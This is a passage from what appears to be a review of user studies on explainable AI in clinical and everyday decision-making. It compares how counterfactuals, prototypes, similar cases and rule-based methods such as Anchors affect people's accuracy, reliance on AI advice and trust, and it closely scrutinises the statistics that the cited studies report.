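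A d of 1.55 is very large. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the average person in the counterfactual group would have done better than about 94% of the LIME group. People who saw counterfactuals were also more confident, but only in the predictions they got right.

However, the prediction task favoured counterfactuals. A counterfactual always moves the image towards the opposite answer, so if the haze in the lungs cleared as the slider moved, the AI must have diagnosed pneumonia. Neither kind of heatmap reveals the answer this way. Participants could therefore score well without learning anything they could apply to a new X-ray shown without an explanation.

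The written descriptions are better evidence of whether participants understood the model. After the 12 X-rays, participants wrote what they thought the AI relied on. The counterfactual group more often named the haziness of the lungs, the correct answer. People who had seen heatmaps often mentioned the abdomen, the spine or other places where colour had appeared. The counterfactual group's advantage was smaller than on the prediction task but still substantial.

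The result for trust is harder to interpret. Ud Din and colleagues write in their imaging review that counterfactuals did better than both alternatives on every measure, including trust, but the difference in trust between the counterfactual and LIME groups was not significant. It is also unclear whether more trust was desirable, because the AI was wrong half the time. The more worrying result is that the LIME group trusted the AI about as much as the counterfactual group did while understanding it less.

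Nobody in this experiment had to make a diagnosis with the AI's help, so it did not test whether counterfactuals make doctors more accurate. The task also suited counterfactuals, because pneumonia appears as a change in texture, which a heatmap can locate but not describe. Mertes and colleagues do not claim the same advantage for tasks that depend on where an object is, and they expect experts to find their exaggerated images less helpful.

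### Prototypes and the age of a pregnancy

Nicolson and colleagues tested prototypes with nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar. Each clinician estimated the age of pregnancies from 65 ultrasound images of the fetal head, in three stages at least a day apart. They worked first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and its prototypes. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, but in this study they had to judge by eye, which none of them had trained to do.

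| Stage | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 23.5 days |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| With the estimate and prototypes | 14.3 days |
| Model alone | 9.4 days |

The estimate clearly helped (p = 0.008), but the extra gain of 1.4 days with the prototypes could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). The clinicians were also doing the task for the third time, so practice might account for some of that gain. Even with both the estimate and the prototypes, they were less accurate than the model.

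Individual clinicians differed widely from the average. Six improved when they saw the prototypes and four got worse. Two people's errors fell by 7.1 days, and another's rose by 4.6. Some of this spread would occur by chance even if prototypes had no effect. But people who rated the prototypes as more helpful also tended to improve more (r = −0.74 between the helpfulness rating and the change in error). Studies of other explanations have usually found a weaker match between ratings and performance. A hospital could not use these ratings to decide who should see the prototypes, because clinicians gave them after the test. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI would not help either, since they did not predict who would benefit.

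The clinicians' comments suggest why some did badly. One wrote that the highlighted boxes sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the front, even when the new image showed the head in a different position. The network had found a match, but the clinician could not see what it was, which is the weakness of "this looks like that" explanations. Another clinician found the explanations confusing and stopped looking at the model's estimates, although they were mostly good, saying the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". This clinician's agreement with the model fell from 97% to 69%, and their average error rose by 4.4 days.

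To measure reliance on a numerical estimate, the researchers used weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − model's estimate)

If a clinician first estimates 30 weeks, the model estimates 26 and the clinician settles on 27, the weight is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. The average weight was 0.65 without prototypes and 0.71 with them, not a significant change. The researchers counted reliance as appropriate if a clinician moved towards a model estimate that was better than their own first estimate, or did not move towards one that was worse. By this standard, 65.8% of decisions were appropriate without prototypes and 69.2% with them (p = 0.3). Trust did not change significantly either. After the study, the clinicians' average comfort with using machine learning for this task in their own practice had fallen from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5.

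### Similar cases without a prediction

Both studies that the imaging review credits with improving safety come from a research group in Milan that wants to make doctors less likely to follow decision support automatically. Its "frictional" designs deliberately add some effort so that the doctor has to think before accepting an answer.

In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) asked 16 orthopaedists to look for spinal fractures in 18 X-rays. After each doctor gave a first answer, the system showed three similar X-rays with known diagnoses. Two supported the doctor's answer and one had the opposite diagnosis. The doctor then gave a final answer. Because the system made no prediction, the cases were closer to a second opinion than to an explanation of its output.

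Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The review calls this a significant improvement, but the paper gives a p-value of 0.53. Only 16 of the 288 decisions changed, with 11 changes correcting a mistake and five introducing one. If the cases had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in five. The paper also reports a significantly positive odds ratio, but the ratio calculated from its own counts is 1.14, with a 95% interval of about 0.76 to 1.71, which includes 1 (no effect).

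The rates reported for the two groups of doctors correspond to the following counts:

| Group | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes introduced |
|---|---|---|
| 10 specialists | 10 | 2 |
| 6 residents | 1 | 3 |

The residents rated the similar cases as more useful than the specialists did, although the residents gained nothing from them. The specialists started with lower accuracy (76%, against 83% for the residents), so they also had more mistakes to correct. With so few changes, the difference between the groups only justifies running a larger study. The researchers estimate that detecting an overall effect of the size they observed would take about 6,000 decisions.

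The individual X-rays are more informative. For an X-ray showing a type of fracture that accounts for only about 3% of cases, the system found another of the same type. In two difficult cases, it retrieved fractures in the same corner of the vertebra, which pointed towards the right answer. But the closest matches for a fracture that is hard to see on a plain X-ray had no fracture, and the closest match for a healthy spine had a fracture. Retrieval by appearance was least reliable when the appearance was ambiguous, which is when doctors most need help.

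The study had no group that simply looked at each X-ray again, so a second look might explain some of the corrections. It also could not test over-reliance in the usual way, because there was no wrong prediction to follow. *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations* (Cabitza and Parimbelli, 2026) argues that reference cases can reduce automation bias. Withholding the prediction prevents users from copying a wrong one, but it also removes the part of the system that helped most in the other experiments.

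### Evidence for both diagnoses

The group's other study, *From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025), tested a "judicial" system that presents evidence for opposing diagnoses, as lawyers for two sides would, and leaves the decision to the doctor. Spine surgeons and radiologists diagnosed 18 difficult X-rays, first alone and then with the system. The paper reports 16 participants, but the imaging review lists ten.

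Experienced participants became more accurate on complex cases (p = 0.045), and confidence also rose. Less experienced participants benefited less, perhaps because weighing two sets of evidence took too much effort. The evidence for the accuracy gain is weak, because the p-value is close to 0.05 and applies to one group of doctors on one group of cases. The study compared participants with themselves, so it does not show that judicial help is better than an ordinary prediction.

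The review classes this study as example-based, but doctors saw activation maps rather than similar patients or altered images. Each doctor saw one heatmap supporting a fracture and another supporting its absence. If the gain is real, heatmaps may work better when they show support for both answers than for only one. Testing this would require giving some doctors one map and others two, with the same X-rays and the same number of wrong predictions.

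## Rule-based explanations: stating sufficient conditions

Doctors already use if-then rules in guidelines, triage charts and risk scores, so a rule-based explanation of an AI prediction looks familiar to them. How far they can rely on it depends on where the rule came from. Some models consist entirely of rules, so the rule on the screen is the one the model used to make the prediction. For a neural network, a program has to search for a rule that fits the model's behaviour.

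### When the rules are the model

The invented ward model is small enough to write as a decision list. A computer starts at the top and stops at the first line that fits the patient:

1. If respiratory rate is above 20 and lactate is above 2, the risk is 21%.
2. Otherwise, if respiratory rate is above 20, the risk is 11%.
3. Otherwise, if lactate is above 2, the risk is 9%.
4. Otherwise, the risk is 5%.

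The order of the lines matters. A nurse who read only the second line would think that everyone who breathes fast has a risk of 11%, but that figure excludes patients who also have a high lactate, because the first line already covers them. To understand the last line of a 30-line list, a reader might have to keep the 29 earlier lines in mind.

Clinical scores are closely related to decision lists. CHADS₂ estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for a previous stroke. If a clinic treats everyone with at least two points as high-risk, the score is equivalent to seven short rules. A previous stroke is enough by itself to classify someone as high-risk, and so is any of the six pairs of the other factors.

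Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, developed software that learns a decision list from data. It collects a large set of candidate rules, then searches for orderings that fit the known outcomes, favouring short lists with few conditions in each line. They reported that their model was as easy to interpret as CHADS₂ and more accurate, and that it matched the best machine-learning methods of the time. They also described one of their lists, for predicting who survived the Titanic, as "possibly one of many such lists". A different list, using different factors, might have predicted survival just as well.

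If a rule list predicts as well as a neural network, there is little reason to use the network, because the list needs no separate explanation. A developer with a few dozen laboratory values should probably try a list first. Rule lists are harder to apply to scans and free text. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) argue that almost no readable system of rules suits images or text, and that such systems are sometimes too inaccurate for other data.

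### Anchors: finding a rule for another model

Ribeiro and colleagues designed their method, Anchors, for models that nobody can read. An anchor is a set of conditions that fixes the prediction. As long as a patient meets them, changing the other features almost never alters the model's output. The program builds the rule up one condition at a time:

1. It starts with an empty rule, which every patient meets.
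2. It makes candidate rules by adding one condition that is true of the current patient, such as "respiratory rate above 20".
3. For each candidate, it creates altered patients who meet the condition but whose other values come from patients picked at random.
4. It runs the model on the altered patients and counts how often the prediction stays the same.
5. It keeps the best candidates, adds another condition to each and tests them again.
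6. Among the rules that keep the prediction the same often enough, it returns the one that applies to the most patients.

Two quantities control the search:

precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z meets A )

coverage(A) = P( z meets A )

Here A is the rule, x is the real patient, z is a randomly altered one and f is the model's decision, such as "alert" or "no alert". The program searches for the rule with the highest coverage whose precision reaches a chosen threshold. It can only estimate precision from a sample, so it also needs a margin for error. Ribeiro and colleagues required a precision of 95% and accepted a 5% chance that the true figure was lower.

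To see how this works for the invented patient, imagine a ward of 100 people:

| | Lactate 2 or below | Lactate above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate 20 or below | 56 patients | 14 patients |
| Respiratory rate above 20 | 24 patients | 6 patients |

Only the six patients in the bottom right corner set off an alert. The program's candidates for the current patient would score as follows:

| Rule for "alert" | Patients who meet it | Precision | Coverage |
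|---|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 100 | 6% | 100% |
| Rate above 20 | 30 | 20% | 30% |
| Lactate above 2 | 20 | 30% | 20% |
| Rate above 20 and lactate above 2 | 6 | 100% | 6% |
| The same, and heart rate above 100 | 4 | 100% | 4% |

"Rate above 20" fails because 24 of the 30 patients who meet it have a normal lactate, and the model gives them 11%, which is below the alert threshold. Adding the lactate condition raises precision to 100%. Adding a heart rate condition as well leaves precision unchanged and excludes two patients, so the program returns the rule with two conditions.

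Running the model on thousands of altered patients takes time, so the program doesn't test every candidate rule equally. It concentrates on the best candidate and the next best until the difference is clear. Ribeiro and colleagues needed between a few seconds and a few minutes for each explanation. Goerke and Lang, in a textbook chapter on the method, show that the work grows at least with the square of the number of features. *MAnchors* (2025) describes a way to speed up the search by reusing rules from earlier cases.

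A rule's precision measures how consistently the model gives the same answer when the rule's conditions are met, not how often that answer is right. The two-condition rule has a precision of 100%, yet by the model's estimate 79% of the patients who meet it will not deteriorate. *A Comparative Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2021) prints an anchor from health records with the prediction "Dead", a precision of 0.96 and a coverage of 0.22. This precision means that the model predicts death for 96% of the patients who meet the anchor's conditions, but a doctor could easily take it to mean that 96% of them die.

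### Sufficient is not the same as necessary

Unlike a counterfactual, an anchor shows which changes would leave the prediction the same. For the invented patient, no change in heart rate would cancel the alert.

A clinician cannot always work out the counterfactuals from a rule. In the toy model this is possible, because breaking either condition cancels the alert. But suppose the hospital adds a second trigger, so that the model also raises an alert whenever a patient's oxygen saturation is below 85%, and this patient's is 82%. The rule "rate above 20 and lactate above 2" would still have a precision of 100%. If the lactate fell to 2, the patient would no longer meet the rule, but the alert would continue because of the oxygen level. A clinician who treated the rule as a list of things to correct would wrongly expect the alert to stop.

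The opposite mistake is to assume that anyone who does not meet the rule is safe. With the second trigger in place, a patient with normal breathing and normal lactate could still set off an alert. Some methods reduce both risks by giving a rule and counterfactuals together. One such method, LORE, fits a small decision tree around the current case and derives both from the tree. *The Shape of Explanations* (Mullins, 2023) compares LORE with Anchors.

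### Long rules and narrow coverage

Rules work best for clear-cut cases. In a census example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicted with a probability of only 57% that a man earned over $50,000 a year. Almost any change to his record would have altered the prediction, so the anchor needed nine conditions, including his age band, race, occupation and education. The rule was correct, but it revealed little except that the case was borderline. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME's feature scores may be more useful for such cases. This is a serious weakness in a hospital, because borderline patients are often the ones a clinician most wants help with.

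Even ordinary anchors may apply to few other people. Ribeiro and colleagues measured average coverage for three kinds of model on three datasets:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10.7% | 9.7% | 7.6% |
| Rearrest after prison | 6.8% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Loans | 28.6% | 28.4% | 16.6% |

Coverage was lowest for the neural network on every dataset. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) similarly reports relatively high coverage for decision trees and random forests but not for a more complex model. Rules are therefore least reusable for the models that most need explaining. Choosing a varied set of anchors helps increase coverage. On one dataset, ten well-chosen rules covered about half the cases.

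The reverse problem occurs with common predictions. In the invented ward, 94 of 100 patients have no alert, so a rule with no conditions predicts "no alert" with a precision of 94%, just below the threshold. If only four patients set off alerts, its precision would be 96%, and the program could stop at once and return an empty explanation. Goerke and Lang warn about this kind of imbalance, using cervical cancer data in which healthy patients far outnumber those with the disease. Most hospital alerts concern rare events, so developers will often face this problem.

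### Arbitrary cut-offs and competing rules

Before Anchors starts its search, someone usually has to divide continuous values into bands. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, lists arbitrary thresholds among the method's limitations. Suppose the software divides lactate at 1.4 and 2.6 because those values split the hospital's patients into equal groups. The rule for the invented patient would then contain "lactate above 2.6", although 2.6 has no meaning in medicine or in the model. A doctor might conclude that 2.3 is acceptable, even though the model treats 2.3 and 3.0 identically.

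A condition with only one limit can also cover too wide a range. "Respiratory rate above 20" includes a rate of 70, which the program may never have tested. Mullins argues that rules should have both upper and lower limits if nobody knows how the values are distributed.

Several rules can also explain one prediction equally well. Consider a ward patient with a respiratory rate of 16, a lactate of 1.2 and no alert. The rules "if lactate is 2 or below, there is no alert" and "if respiratory rate is 20 or below, there is no alert" both have a precision of 100%. The lactate rule covers 80 of the 100 patients and the breathing rule covers 70, so Anchors would return the lactate rule and leave breathing out. On a ward where high lactate was more common than fast breathing, it would return the breathing rule for the same patient and model. Mullins notes that users may prefer a rule that contains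 the features they care about, even if its coverage is lower. An interface could show both rules.

Correlated values distort the search itself. In the invented ward, fast breathing and high lactate are unrelated. Suppose that on another ward of 100 patients, 30 breathe fast, 20 have high lactate and 12 have both. The rule "lactate above 2" would correctly predict an alert for 12 of the 20 real patients it covers, or 60%. But Anchors gives each altered patient the respiratory rate of a randomly chosen patient, and only 30% of patients breathe fast. It would therefore estimate the rule's precision at 30% instead of 60%.

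### Images have no obvious conditions

A rule needs conditions that people can name. For a photograph, Ribeiro and colleagues use patches of the picture as the conditions and look for patches that are enough for the prediction. They test these patches by keeping them and covering the rest of the picture with parts of another image. In their example, a network still recognised a beagle with over 90% confidence when the dog's face appeared under water, in the sky or on a human body.

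This showed that the network did not need legs or a sensible background to make its prediction. However, the explanation was a set of highlighted patches. On a chest X-ray, "if these patches are present, the model predicts pneumonia" would look to a radiologist much like a heatmap. Goerke and Lang point out that coverage also loses its meaning, because there is no obvious way to decide whether another patient's scan contains the same patch. A rule for a scan would be more useful if it used concepts, such as "irregular border and more than three colours".

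### Rules help people know when they don't know

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors with 26 students who had studied machine learning. The students saw a model's predictions with LIME scores or anchors, then predicted its output for new cases. They could answer "I don't know", and the researchers asked them to do so unless they were very confident. The results for the income model, after a single explanation, were:

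| Explanation | Cases answered | Correct when answered | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 29.8 |
| LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 28.5 |
| Anchor | 43.1% | 100% | 13.0 |

Out of every 100 cases, students who saw LIME scores predicted about 61 correctly and 28 incorrectly, and passed on 11. Students who saw an anchor predicted 43 correctly and none incorrectly, and passed on 57. The anchors helped students recognise which cases the explanation did not cover, which is valuable if a wrong guess has serious consequences.

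The advantage was not consistent, though. For the rearrest model, precision was about the same after one LIME explanation (98.1%) as after one anchor (97.8%). After a second explanation, precision was much higher with anchors than with LIME for that model, but slightly lower for the income model.

Rules can also make an objectionable model easy to spot, even for people with no training in statistics. For example, the problem with using the rearrest model to decide bail is obvious from one of its anchors, which read, in part, "male, black, 1 to 5 priors, not married".

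### Strep throat: a familiar score against AI advice

The Centor score estimates the chance that a sore throat is caused by streptococcal bacteria, which antibiotics can treat. It gives points for fever, swollen neck glands, pus on the tonsils and the absence of a cough, and a modified version adjusts for age. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) compared the score with AI advice among 121 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat patients remotely.

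Each participant judged four cases with the modified Centor score, then four others with an AI prediction based on a photograph of the throat. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see the prediction supported by the system's general accuracy, by feature scores for signs such as redness and pus, or by similar cases with both diagnoses.

| Help | Strep cases identified | Other cases identified | Agreement with advice | Trust out of 7 |
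|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centor score | 10% | 75% | 42% | 4.95 |
| AI with accuracy figures | 62% | 77% | 69% | 4.65 |
| AI with feature scores | 60% | 65% | 63% | 4.62 |
| AI with similar cases | 62% | 90% | 76% | 4.82 |

The Centor screen showed a low probability of strep for every patient, 11–17% for those who had the infection and 5–10% for those who did not, which helps explain why the familiar score appeared to do very badly. A clinician who saw a probability of 11–17% and answered "no strep" was reading the score sensibly, but the researchers counted that answer as both a missed case and a disagreement with the advice. The AI, by contrast, displayed a plain "positive" or "negative". Doctors normally use the Centor score to decide who needs a throat swab, and even its highest values correspond to only about a 50% chance of strep.

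The AI was also a mock-up that was always right, so agreeing with it was always correct and the study could not detect over-reliance. No group saw the AI's answer without any support, so the effect of the explanations is unknown. The accuracy figures mostly show that a correct, definite answer is more helpful than a low probability.

Participants trusted the Centor score significantly more than the AI with accuracy figures or feature scores, though by only about 0.3 points, and they followed it much less. They also rated their understanding of it highest, at 5.20 out of 7. For patients without strep, they asked for a confirmatory test in 30% of cases with the Centor score and in 40–51% with the AI. Gomez and colleagues attribute the higher trust to the score's long use and its endorsement by professional bodies. If this plausible explanation is right, a similar format might not be enough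 to earn the same trust for a new rule extracted from a neural network.

### AraucanaXAI: flowcharts for emergency doctors

AraucanaXAI creates artificial patients similar to the current one and fits a small decision tree to the model's predictions for them. The real patient's path through the tree can be read as an if-then rule. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed these trees to ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, alongside SHAP charts and a Bayesian network, which represents how variables depend on one another. The AI predicted whether patients with COVID-19 needed a hospital bed. In two of the 50 cases, the tree's prediction differed from that of the model it was meant to explain.

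SHAP was the favourite overall, especially among infectious disease specialists, who chose it in 72% of cases. Emergency doctors chose it in 44% and AraucanaXAI in 36%. One emergency doctor, who talked through the cases aloud, liked how AraucanaXAI's trees resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency staff use. But the two clinicians whom the researchers timed spent over 30 seconds reading each tree, compared with 17 seconds for each SHAP chart.

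The 86% compliance rate mentioned earlier comes from this study. In the original paper, it is the average over all 100 judgements, half of them about correct predictions. Ud Din and colleagues' review describes it as compliance "even on deliberately misclassified cases", which could suggest that it covers only the wrong predictions. The rate for those must still have been high, at least 72%, because clinicians would have accepted 36 of the 50 even if all 14 disagreements concerned wrong predictions.

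But the figure can't be attributed to the trees, or to any other explanation, because clinicians gave one answer per case after seeing all three explanations, and nobody judged the cases without them. The five correct predictions always came first, which may have encouraged clinicians to accept the rest. "Wrong" meant that the AI disagreed with what the hospital had done during the pandemic. Some of those patients were borderline, so a clinician who sided with the AI may have had good reason to.

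### How little clinicians have seen of rules

Clinicians have tested rules less than any other main type of explanation. Ud Din and colleagues classify only one of their 51 imaging studies as rule-based, but their list of methods includes four studies (under 8%) that used some kind of rule, such as Anchors or AraucanaXAI. Outside imaging, Brown and colleagues showed anchors to ward clinicians, and other researchers have compared rules with examples in diabetes advice for people without medical training.

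For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 heart specialists and nurses in Germany. Participants saw an anchor, a SHAP chart and a set of counterfactuals for one patient at risk of worsening heart failure. Ten ranked the anchor last and two ranked it first. The anchor contained only two blood values, and ten participants thought it was too obvious or simplistic to be useful. One said, "I already knew that." Four also objected that it predicted only a broad risk band of 67–100%, which would not help them decide which patients to see first.

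Designers cannot easily resolve this complaint, because a short rule with wide coverage will often repeat what a specialist already knows, while a longer one takes more time to read and applies to fewer patients. Participants did see uses for short rules. One suggested putting them in discharge letters to general practitioners, and another would have welcomed them outside their own specialty, where they would not already know which values mattered.

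## Comparisons among general users

Researchers who directly compare types of explanation often recruit members of the public, who are easier to find than doctors and can take part online. They can then randomly assign hundreds of people to different explanations and choose how much of the advice is wrong. But most participants have little professional knowledge to check an explanation against, so the results may not apply in a hospital.

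### Insulin advice with rules or examples

For *Evaluating XAI* (2021), van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues asked healthy Dutch adults to imagine that they had type 1 diabetes and had to work out how much insulin to take before a meal. A fictitious system advised them to take a higher or lower dose than usual, based on three factors, such as the temperature, hours of sleep and planned exercise.

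One group saw the advice with a rule that gave the threshold at which the advice would have changed. A second group saw the advice with two similar past situations, one where the same advice had proved correct and one where the opposite advice had proved correct. A control group saw only the advice. The rules also worked as counterfactuals because they covered both sides of the threshold, so the study does not test rules alone.

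The researchers ran two experiments, each with 45 people. The first measured understanding. After 18 practice situations, participants saw 30 new ones without advice, predicted what the system would recommend and picked the factor that decided it. The second measured decisions with a system that was right only two-thirds of the time, which participants learned from feedback during practice.

| Outcome | Rules compared with no explanation | Examples compared with no explanation |
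|---|---|---|
| Picking the decisive factor | Better (p < 0.001) | No clear difference (p = 0.80) |
| Predicting the advice | No clear difference between groups (p = 0.26) | As for rules |
| Self-rated understanding | Higher (p = 0.001) | No clear difference (p = 0.28) |
| Following the advice | More often (p = 0.049) | More often (p < 0.001) |
| Making the correct decision | No clear difference between groups (p = 0.19) | As for rules |

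People who had seen rule-based explanations were better at naming the factor that mattered and felt they understood the system better, but they were not reliably better at predicting what it would do. Across all participants, self-rated understanding had almost no correlation with correct predictions (r = −0.007). Several people said afterwards that the explanations were hard to apply to new situations, and some wanted to know why a rule held.

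However, the experiment may have missed a real benefit. With 15 people per group, it could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. The advice was also fairly intuitive, since even the control group picked the decisive factor almost 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The second experiment is useful because van der Waa and colleagues measured accuracy separately from persuasion, which they defined as how often people followed the advice, whether or not it was correct. As with the clinicians who received ten alerts, two people can follow advice equally often but make different numbers of correct decisions.

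Both types of explanation made people follow the advice more often but did not clearly make them more accurate. When there are only two possible answers, each additional piece of advice that people follow adds a correct decision if the advice is right and removes one if it is wrong. If accuracy stayed the same, half of the additional advice that people followed must have been wrong. The example group was slightly more accurate than the others, so the share of its additional advice that was wrong may have been a little lower.

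The evidence that rules persuade people is weaker than the evidence that examples do. The effect of rules was significant only after the researchers excluded one person in the rule group, who had followed the advice a third of the time. The difference between rules and examples was not significant (p = 0.07).

### Recidivism and what users already know

Xinru Wang and Ming Yin tested four kinds of explanation on people who had to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. Two were feature-based, showing either how important each feature was to the model in general or how much it contributed to the current prediction. The other two showed similar past cases or counterfactuals. Wang and Yin examined whether each kind helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree.

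Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, summarise Wang and Yin's finding that when people knew something about the subject, contribution scores met more of these aims than the other explanations did, however complex the model was. Wang and Yin also used a task about forest cover, which few people know much about, and many of the explanations met none of the aims in that task.

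A likely reason is that users need to be able to judge feature scores to benefit from them. Most people have some idea of whether previous arrests should count for more than age in predicting reoffending, so they can notice an odd score. Few have a similar sense of how much a forest's slope and soil should count. By this reasoning, feature scores should work better for clinicians than for the public, at least when the features are familiar measurements such as lactate. This applies less to heatmaps, since a patch of pixels has no obvious correct weight.

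### Examples that expose the AI's mistakes

Wang and Yin found that similar cases did less than feature scores to help people rely on AI appropriately. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite in a small study of 26 people. Half used census data to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Most participants had a graduate degree, and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning.

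Participants first judged 16 cases alone. They then thought aloud while judging the same cases with AI predictions. Eight of the predictions came with LIME feature scores, and the other eight came with the two most similar cases from the training data. For each similar case, participants saw the AI's prediction and the true answer. The researchers chose the 16 cases so that the AI was right on 62.5% of them.

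| Task | Without AI | AI with feature scores | AI with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

With examples, people did better than they or the AI did alone, which is rare in this field. When the AI was right, accuracy was higher with both types of explanation. When it was wrong, people with examples did about as well as they had without AI, while people with feature scores did worse, although the drop was only marginally significant for income (p = 0.09).

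Chen and colleagues also report what the examples showed in each decision, so readers can see where the advantage came from. The table covers the 78 decisions in which participants had examples and the AI was wrong.

| The AI's record on the two similar cases | Decisions | Participant was right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on both | 23 | 20 (87%) |
| Wrong on one | 22 | 5 (23%) |
| Right on both | 33 | 9 (27%) |

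With feature scores, participants were right in 16 of 78 such decisions (21%). Examples therefore had a large advantage only when they showed the AI failing twice on similar cases. The contrast remained among participants whose own first answer was wrong. Seven of the eight who saw two AI failures corrected their answer, compared with three of the 32 who did not. In this study, two failures appeared only when the AI's prediction was wrong.

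A simple message, such as "the AI was wrong on both of the most similar past cases", might have worked just as well. This message would also appear less often with a more accurate model, which makes fewer mistakes. But the think-aloud sessions showed that the examples had other benefits, such as teaching a few participants about relevant features. One participant complained that the coloured highlights on the biographies made them "think less".

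The study had no group that saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so it cannot show how much either explanation added to the prediction. Thinking aloud may also have made participants study the examples more carefully than they would at work.

### No improvement in reliance when identifying birds

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, ran a larger randomised experiment that included the missing group and did not ask anyone to think aloud. The 274 participants identified the bird species in 12 photographs, with a reference picture of each species. They gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The AI was right on seven of the 12 photographs.

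Each group saw the AI's suggestion with either no explanation, SHAP highlights, two similar photographs from the training data, or those photographs with highlights. To measure reliance, the researchers recorded how often people who had answered wrongly switched to the AI's correct suggestion, and how often people who had answered correctly kept their answer when the AI's suggestion differed.

| Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Switched to a correct suggestion | Kept a correct answer |
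|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI suggestion alone | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| With highlights | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| With similar photographs | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| With both | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

None of the explanations significantly improved either kind of reliance compared with showing the suggestion alone. People who saw similar photographs, with or without highlights, were less likely to keep a correct answer than people who saw only the suggestion (95% interval for the difference: 1.0 to 24.6 percentage points). They were also more likely to switch to a correct suggestion than people who saw only highlights. Similar photographs therefore seem to have made the AI more persuasive whether it was right or wrong, as the examples did in the insulin experiment.

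Casolin and colleagues did not show the AI's predictions or the true species for the similar photographs, because they wanted the examples and the highlights to contain equivalent information. Chen and colleagues' examples had included these details, which exposed the AI's mistakes. For 10 of the 12 birds, both photographs showed the species the AI had suggested. A wrong suggestion therefore usually came with two pictures of the wrong species, chosen because they looked like the bird being identified.

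In another part of the study, participants tried to guess the AI's suggestion for four new birds from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong and both photographs matched its suggestion, people who saw photographs guessed correctly 34 percentage points more often than those who saw only highlights. However, they could do this by recognising the species in the photographs. The researchers acknowledge that being able to tell what the AI predicted does not mean understanding why it made that prediction.

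### Loan decisions with four types of explanation

Cau and Spano's experiment is unusual because it tested feature-based, example-based, rule-based and counterfactual explanations on the same loan-approval task. They recruited 288 people online, few of whom had experience of approving loans, and divided them into six groups of 48. One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its general accuracy. The other four groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation: SHAP scores, three similar applicants, an anchor rule or three counterfactual applicants.

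Everyone practised on eight loan applications with feedback, then decided eight more without it, earning a small bonus for each correct decision. The AI was right on five of these eight.

| The AI's prediction | Applications | Share of participants who followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with high confidence | 2 | 90% and 85% |
| Right, with low confidence | 3 | 71%, 56% and 44% |
| Wrong, with low confidence | 1 | 72% |
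| Wrong, with high confidence | 2 | 85% and 73% |

On average, the 240 people who saw the AI's predictions followed 77% of the wrong ones and 69% of the right ones. They made the correct decision 52% of the time, which is little better than chance and worse than the AI's 62.5%. High displayed confidence multiplied the odds of following the AI by about 3.4, a much clearer effect than any explanation had. Yet people who saw explanations ranked them as more important to their decisions than the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy.

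### Did counterfactuals make people more accurate?

Cau and Spano's evidence is weaker than the claim in their abstract that counterfactuals "enhanced overall accuracy". Because they were testing several hypotheses, they decided in advance to count an effect on accuracy as significant only if its p-value was below 0.01, and the p-value for counterfactuals was 0.0149. In the journal version of the same study, they add that pairwise tests found no significant difference in accuracy between any two groups.

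Feature scores did almost as well as counterfactuals. For someone who would otherwise be right half the time, counterfactuals would raise accuracy to an estimated 60% or so, and feature scores to about 58%. The study therefore gives little reason to choose counterfactuals over feature scores if the goal is accuracy.

In an analysis added after their planned tests, the researchers let the effect of each explanation depend on whether the AI was right. For counterfactuals, the estimate was +0.87 on the log-odds scale, with an adjustment of −0.84 when the AI was right. If the model was coded in the usual way, the effect was +0.87 when the AI was wrong and 0.03, or practically nothing, when it was right.

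If that reading is correct, counterfactuals helped people reject wrong predictions and made no difference to how they handled correct ones. Designers would want this pattern, but the researchers thought instead that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow correct predictions and sometimes confused them. The reading above also rests on only three wrong predictions, so it needs testing on many more applications.

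Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature scores (p = 0.015). But when the AI was right, participants shown counterfactuals found the decisions easier than otherwise expected. A lender that chose explanations by how clear people find them would probably reject counterfactuals, even if they were the most useful.

### Differences in what the examples showed

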